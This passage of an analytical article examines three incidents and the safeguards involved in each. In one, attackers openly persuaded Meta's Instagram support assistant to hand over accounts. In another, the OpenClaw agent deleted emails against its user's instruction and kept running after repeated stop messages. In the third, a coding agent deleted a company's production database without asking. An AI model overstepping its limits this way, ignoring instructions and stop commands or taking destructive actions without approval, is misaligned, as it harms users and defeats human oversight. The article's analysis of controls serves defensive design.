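Calling the attack prompt injection also suggests the wrong repair. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, argued that it hardly qualified as prompt injection (Willison, 2026). The attackers asked openly for what they wanted, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions might have found nothing. He advised against giving a support bot the power to hand over an account in one step. A security executive quoted by Reuters similarly blamed "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

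Requiring the email address to match blocks attackers, but it also blocks people who need help because they have lost access to their old email. They need another way to prove who they are, such as a device they have used before or a document that a person reviews. If an assistant judges that proof, there is again a risk that an attacker will persuade it to grant access. Removing the assistant altogether could also reduce recoveries. Meta says its support agents helped raise the number of users recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada by 30% in 2025.

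### What Meta changed

Meta says that on the day it discovered the attacks, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path and cancelled every outstanding reset link that the path had produced. It required owners of potentially affected accounts to authenticate again. Before relaunching the tool, it planned to add a check that compares the email address with existing account information before any reset. It also began reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

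Meta paused one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat", and left its other AI support products running, according to documents that Isaac and Tan saw. That is reasonable if the fault was confined to one code path, but much less so if the assistants can be persuaded to make other harmful changes. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* noted reports that takeovers continued after Meta announced the fix, so the fix may have been incomplete at first.

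Testers could have found this fault simply by requesting a reset to an address that wasn't on file. The test has to go through the same code path as a real customer's request, because testing only the assistant's replies, or only the address comparison in another part of the software, would miss the fault.

### The email agent that didn't wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent unconnected with Meta's support assistant, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails without first showing her a plan, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

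The agent was required to get Yue's approval before its first mutating call. This check was meant to run inside the agent, so it depended on the agent retaining her instruction and stopping. She had good reason to expect it to stop, because the same workflow had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox.

But a run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If she had tried it 20 times without a problem, the results would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level, even if the trials were independent and resembled the real task. The real inbox was also much larger.

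In a post that Willison quotes, Yue wrote that the size of the inbox triggered compaction and that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. In compaction, the program summarizes older parts of a conversation to save space.

This explanation is plausible and fits the difference between the two inboxes. Dataconomy repeats it as fact, but CoClaw, a site about the software, points out the public record doesn't independently confirm it. Confirming it would take the agent's log, including the summary it produced and the text the model received just before the first deletion.

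The agent's later reply is weak evidence against the explanation. SmarterArticles reports that when Yue asked whether it remembered being told not to act without her approval, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." But her question restated the rule, so the agent could have agreed even if the original instruction had been missing from its context earlier.

Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. The screenshots that Willison describes show Yue sending "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent continued to run commands. These were new messages, so a summary of the older conversation couldn't have removed them. The program may not have passed them to the model until the current run of commands finished, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Yue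 couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

The possible causes call for different repairs:

| Possible cause | Repair | Would it help if another cause was responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| The summary dropped the instruction | Keep the user's instructions out of the part that the program summarizes | No, if the agent ignored an instruction it still had |
| The agent had the instruction and ignored it | Block every deletion until the program has a record of approval | Yes, it also works if the summary dropped the instruction |
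| Stop messages didn't reach the model in time | Add a stop control that cuts off access to the mailbox | It limits the damage but doesn't prevent the first deletion |

The second repair is the most useful because it doesn't require anyone to work out why the agent acted. An even simpler repair in this case would have been to let the agent read Yue's email but not delete it, since she had asked only for suggestions. She could have granted permission to delete after reviewing the list. This adds a step each time, but that is minor when a mistake can affect hundreds of messages.

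### The deleted company database

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) draws on the account of Jer Crane, the company's founder.

PocketOS had given the agent a routine task. When the agent's login details didn't match what a system expected, it deleted a database volume to fix the mismatch. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, during which rental companies lost access to bookings and customer records. Crane said three months of reservations were gone, but PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

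The agent's rules reportedly prohibited destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. According to Crane, the agent later listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it "should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution". The agent did not ask the user to approve this deletion, and the rule requiring permission apparently depended on the agent to apply it.

A second safeguard was missing. The agent had access to delete live data, and since the deletion went through, no other part of the system can have held it for a person to confirm. That doesn't establish whether the coding tool, the service that stored the data or PocketOS itself should have required the confirmation. Crane criticized the whole industry for connecting agents to production systems before building the necessary safeguards, and didn't blame "one bad agent or one bad API".

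The agent's written explanation may accurately state the rules in its instructions, since a model can read those back. It is much weaker evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible reason whether or not it has access to the real one. The most useful records would be the agent's tool calls, the permissions attached to its credentials and the storage service's log.

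SmarterArticles describes a similar case from *Overeager Coding Agents*, a 2026 study of harmless requests that lead agents to do too much. During a cleanup job, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted every file it found, including the only copy of a file with production credentials. As in the PocketOS case, the user hadn't asked for the damaging action, and the agent treated it as part of the job.

A second model could review such commands, but it would sometimes miss one, as Anthropic's coding verifier did. For an action as damaging as deleting a live database, withholding permission is safer. The agent could prepare the deletion, and a person could carry it out with separate credentials. Delayed deletion would also give the company time to restore the data. Both measures slow routine maintenance, so they suit production data better than temporary test copies.

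### Where each check was placed

| | Meta | OpenClaw | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required check | The email address belongs to the account | Yue approves the changes | The user approves a destructive action |
| Where it was meant to run | In code, before the software sends a reset link | In the agent, following an instruction in the conversation | In the agent, following its safety rules |
| Why it didn't stop the action | A bug in the code that should have compared addresses | The agent lost or ignored the instruction | The agent didn't ask, and no outside control required approval |
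| What followed | Meta disabled the tool and planned to repair the check | Yue stopped the agent at her computer | PocketOS recovered its data |

The OpenClaw and PocketOS cases support putting approval outside the agent. Meta's case shows that moving a check into code isn't enough. The rule was simple and the necessary data was available, but the code that should have applied the rule was faulty.

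An agent that usually waits for approval may skip it only occasionally, which makes the failure hard to reproduce. A missing comparison in code is much easier to reproduce, but anyone who finds it can exploit it repeatedly, which is how a single fault could expose about 20,000 accounts. One repair can also protect all of them, as long as every reset goes through the repaired code.

These incidents can't show how often checks fail. Calculating a failure rate for Meta's tool would require the total number of password resets it handled or, better, the number of requests from people who didn't own the account. The 20,225 wrongful resets would be about 10% of 200,000 resets, but about 0.1% of 20 million. Neither rate would predict future failures, because attackers looked for the flaw and shared it once they found it.

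Three incidents, two inside agents and one in code, are too few to compare how often each kind of failure occurs, and people don't report incidents at random. These three became known because they did visible damage, in Meta's case to prominent accounts, including the Obama White House's.

Many failures do no visible damage. In the benchmark by Zhang, Li and colleagues, agents exceeded their authorization in 20.8% of runs where nothing obviously harmful followed, compared with 17.9% of runs where something did. An email agent that deletes only junk mail, but without permission, breaks the same rule as Yue's agent, and its user may never notice.

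Incident reports also leave out most of the harm caused by overly strict checks. An owner wrongly refused by a recovery tool may lose an account permanently, just like the victim of a takeover, but a single refusal is rarely reported.
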